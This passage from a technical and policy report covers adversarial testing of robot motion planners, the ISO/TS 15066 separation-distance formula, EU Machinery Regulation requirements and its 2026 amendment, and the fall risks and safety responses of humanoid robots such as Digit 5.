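AdvScene, Wu and colleagues' method for the Waymo recordings, searches for starting positions and destinations instead of timing. They report that it substantially increased the rate of collisions that were the tested car's fault. They count the car as at fault if its front edge hits something while the car is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. If the car pulls across someone's path and they run into its side, it is therefore not at fault, and the search is not rewarded for finding that case. Applied to hospital robots, this rule would miss those that cut across people's paths, which is a common nuisance.

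Some methods also discard collisions that the planner could not have avoided. *SaFeR* (2026) keeps only scenarios that are theoretically solvable, and AdvScene rejects collisions in the first second. This is fair to the planner only if the test starts early enough. A hospital robot that takes a blind corner at full speed cannot avoid someone who steps out just in front of it. A test that begins when the person appears would discard this case as unsolvable and miss the planner's mistake, which was taking the corner too fast.

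Even a closed-loop test may not include pedestrians who react. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a learned adversary drives one vehicle against the planner, while people outside vehicles follow recorded movements.

### How much a passed test is worth

An adversarial search that finds no failures has covered only behaviours that its model of people allows, and it may have missed failures among those. If a planner completed a thousand trials with randomly chosen, typical visitors without failing, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. The same number of failure-free search runs can't support that estimate, because the optimiser doesn't choose each behaviour as often as people do. A developer therefore needs random trials as well as adversarial search.

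The failures a search can find depend most on how it models people. A search with one pedestrian at a time would never have found the groups of children who blocked the robot in Osaka. Searching again with a different model is therefore likely to be more useful than running the same search for longer. Just by replacing the discriminator with another measure of naturalness, He and colleagues found some new failures.

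A developer can also test the search by planting a known fault, for example by making the hospital robot ignore anyone who approaches from its left. If the search misses this fault in three runs out of ten, one run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the robot is free of even that kind of fault. Three such runs would be much stronger evidence, since all three would miss the fault only about 3% of the time if their errors were independent.

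## Standards, law and recent incidents

Most rules for robots near people were written for factories, where an employer can train the staff and keep visitors out. Some are laws, and others are technical standards, which are usually voluntary. In the European Union, a product that follows an officially recognised (*harmonised*) standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

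### The protective separation distance

An industrial robot arm can work without a fence if it stops before anyone reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the distance at which it has to start stopping:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The last column of the table gives illustrative values for an arm that moves toward a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 0.3 s to stop.

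| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the arm has stopped | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the arm covers before it reacts | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the arm covers while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the position of the robot | 0.02 m |
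| S | Protective separation distance | 1.86 m |

Unless the system measures the person's speed, the designer has to assume that the person is moving straight toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. That direction is the worst case, but the speed is only a brisk walk. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 s before the arm stops, and could touch it while it was still moving if they also reached out. At the standard's 1.6 m/s, the hospital robot's stopping sum is 2.08 m, before any allowance for reach or sensor error.

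The specification also allows a second approach, in which the arm may touch people only within limits on force and pressure. Startling someone does not count as a failure under either approach.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated these requirements. The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, as Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards* notes. This change is sensible because an arm that is harmless when it carries a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a knife. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. But ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body. A designer who uses the formula for a delivery robot is therefore applying it outside the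 standard's scope.

ISO 13482 is the closest standard for a hospital robot. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and lists hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions and people who have not noticed the robot. ISO's robotics committee has since drafted a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general, so a hospital should check which edition a supplier's certificate refers to.

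### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its Annex III contains the safety requirements, several of which concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

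- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

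The regulation's main list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A robot that updates its model of visitors as it works almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a planner that its developers trained once and then froze does. The answer affects costs as well as design, because a European Parliament summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among the products that need an independent assessment.

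Annex III also forbids potentially hazardous changes to any machine's settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning. A robot that narrowed its safety margin whenever people behaved well might break this rule. The design suggested earlier, in which confidence in a forecast can raise the robot's speed only above a fixed worst-case floor, should be easier to defend.

Annex III also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures or body movement. The machine must tell operators, in terms they can understand, what it will do next and why.

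The word "operators" limits this requirement a good deal. The regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A nurse who loads the medicines is probably an operator, but a visitor in the corridor is not. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the second half of the clause by sending a message to the nurse's phone, without informing the visitor.

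Another clause comes closer to protecting the visitor. It requires that measures against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from interacting with the machine, suit spaces that people and machines share without working together. A robot that kept startling visitors might breach this clause without touching anyone. However, the clause sets no numerical limit like the 15% cap on startled reactions that Kirschner and colleagues used for their robot arm.

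### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) stopped the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, from applying its detailed requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

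Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves machinery without AI-specific protection for two years. The delay is less serious than that suggests. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery is not delayed relative to them. All of these products are a year behind the original timetable.

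The content of the new requirements is a better reason for concern, because the Commission still has to write them. For instance, the AI Act regulates the quality of training data, but the present Annex III does not. If a hospital robot's training recordings included hardly any wheelchair users, such a rule would give an inspector a direct reason to object. Until the Commission writes one, an inspector would have to rely on the general duty to assess and reduce risks, which EUROGIP points out still applies in full.

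### When cutting the power is dangerous

For most machines, the safe response to a fault is to stop and cut the power. A wheeled delivery robot without power stays where it is. Annex III reflects this by requiring the machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop.

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. Suppose a robot of that height loses power while leaning 5 degrees, and falls like a stiff rod. It hits the floor after about 1.3 s, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. Someone walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so a person almost 4 m away when the power failed could still end up underneath. (A real robot would probably buckle at the knees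 and fall differently.)

Annex III permits such machines to stop with the power on, provided they monitor and maintain the stopped state, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements. But a power failure must not create a hazard, and a monitored stop does not help once the battery has failed.

Manufacturers deal with the risk of falling in different ways. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the founder of Neura Robotics says that if the company's 80 kg humanoid cannot recover its balance, it will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases, with the battery low down. For a hospital with flat floors and lifts, wheels seem the better choice unless the job needs legs.

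Manufacturers of balancing robots have no dedicated standard yet. According to BSI's proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, and it still has to go to a vote of ISO's member countries, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

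The Wall Street Journal reported that ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. That date fits the three-year timeline, beginning in July 2025, that a company on the drafting group describes in Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version. On that schedule, the Machinery Regulation will have applied for well over a year before manufacturers of balancing robots have a standard of their own.

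ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots has the same limit. For a humanoid in a shop or a hospital lobby, the committee draft of ISO 25785-1 cites ISO 13482 as an example of a standard to consult.

### The robot that sits down

If Digit 5 detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes close, it can bend its legs and sit down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot also gives visual and sound signals before it moves.

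*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which a humanoid robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The fear in the headline is an interpretation. Türkiye Gazetesi explains that the movement is a programmed safety response and that the system includes a separate safety controller.

Sitting solves much of the problem with cutting the power, because a robot near the floor has little distance to fall. A seated robot is also easier for people to predict than a standing one, because it has to get up before it can step in any direction. To respond this way, the robot only has to detect a person, not estimate whether they are friendly, hostile or distracted.

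The robot has to detect approaching people early. If sitting down takes 2 s (an illustrative figure), a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. At a blind corner, the robot may not have that much warning and could still be lowering itself when the person reaches it. A 129 kg machine that suddenly drops to its knees might also startle someone who has never seen it do this. Trials with people who don't know the robot would show how common this reaction is.

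Anyone can make the robot sit by walking up to it, just as anyone can stop a cautious delivery robot by standing in its way. In a warehouse, this probably delays the robot by a few seconds each time. In a shopping centre, bored children might keep it sitting for most of the day.

The evidence so far comes mainly from the manufacturer. Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, so those hours show little about how safe Digit 5 is beside people. The company writes in *Built for the Real World* that the only functional safety measure on its third-generation robot was a remote emergency stop. Digit 5 clearly improves on that, but Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar wheeled robots and pose a greater safety risk near people.

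### Humanoid incidents in 2026

The Wall Street Journal report mentions two incidents that spread widely online. A humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced uncontrollably at a restaurant. The report does not give a cause for either incident, describe any injury to the child, or establish whether the robots were acting autonomously, repeating a recorded routine or following an operator's commands. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone.

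This account contains no evidence that either robot was planning against an opponent, and as with the shop robot in Saratov, there are simpler explanations. A robot that repeats a recorded dance will kick at the same moment whether or not a child is standing there. If that is what happened in China, keeping the audience out of reach of the robot's legs would have been enough to protect them. A better model of human behaviour would have helped only if the robot used it to interrupt the dance.

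Better records would help investigators tell these causes apart. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record could help with some robots in Europe, but it covers only safety decisions made by software. The manufacturer has to keep it only for national authorities that give a reason for asking, so a child's parents could not demand it under that clause.

### Hostile people, strategic planners and misleading motion

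None of these rules deals directly with adversarial planning, although several affect it. The table summarises how the Machinery Regulation applies.

| Concern | Relevant requirements | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, and safety software needs protection from tampering | People who only block the robot |
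| Strategic planners | The machine must not create dangerous contact, whatever its planner assumes | How the planner models people and whose risk it counts |
| Misleading motion | Self-evolving machines must communicate planned actions to operators | Feints and concealment in front of bystanders |

The clause on malicious attempts could cover pushing a legged robot onto a bystander as well as hacking it. It probably does not cover a false obstacle that only causes a detour, because a delay is not usually a hazard. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone the separate rules on tampering and software logs, partly because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. The July amendment does not postpone those rules.

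The separation formula restricts strategic planning more than the regulation does. The distance is calculated as if the person will keep approaching, so a robot that complies with the formula cannot count on the person yielding and go first at a crossing. Annex III of the regulation sets no separation distance, and a manufacturer could try to justify this behavior in its risk assessment.

The Commission's new requirements may not help much with this. They will apply to AI that is a safety component or is itself a product under the regulation. Under the amendment's preamble, a system meant only for purposes such as automation or efficiency is not a safety component. The requirements would therefore cover a safety filter but might not cover the delivery planner behind it, even if the planner keeps putting people in situations where the filter has to step in.

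Annex III of the AI Act does not mention deceptive movement, but the Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A feint that sent a visitor in front of a trolley could conceivably fall under this ban, but applying it to a robot's path would require a very broad reading.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers had concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

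The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, which are among the most likely to plan against an opponent. A robot built specially for the police could therefore patrol a hospital car park, among staff, without meeting any of the Annex III requirements that apply to a private company's robot doing the same job.
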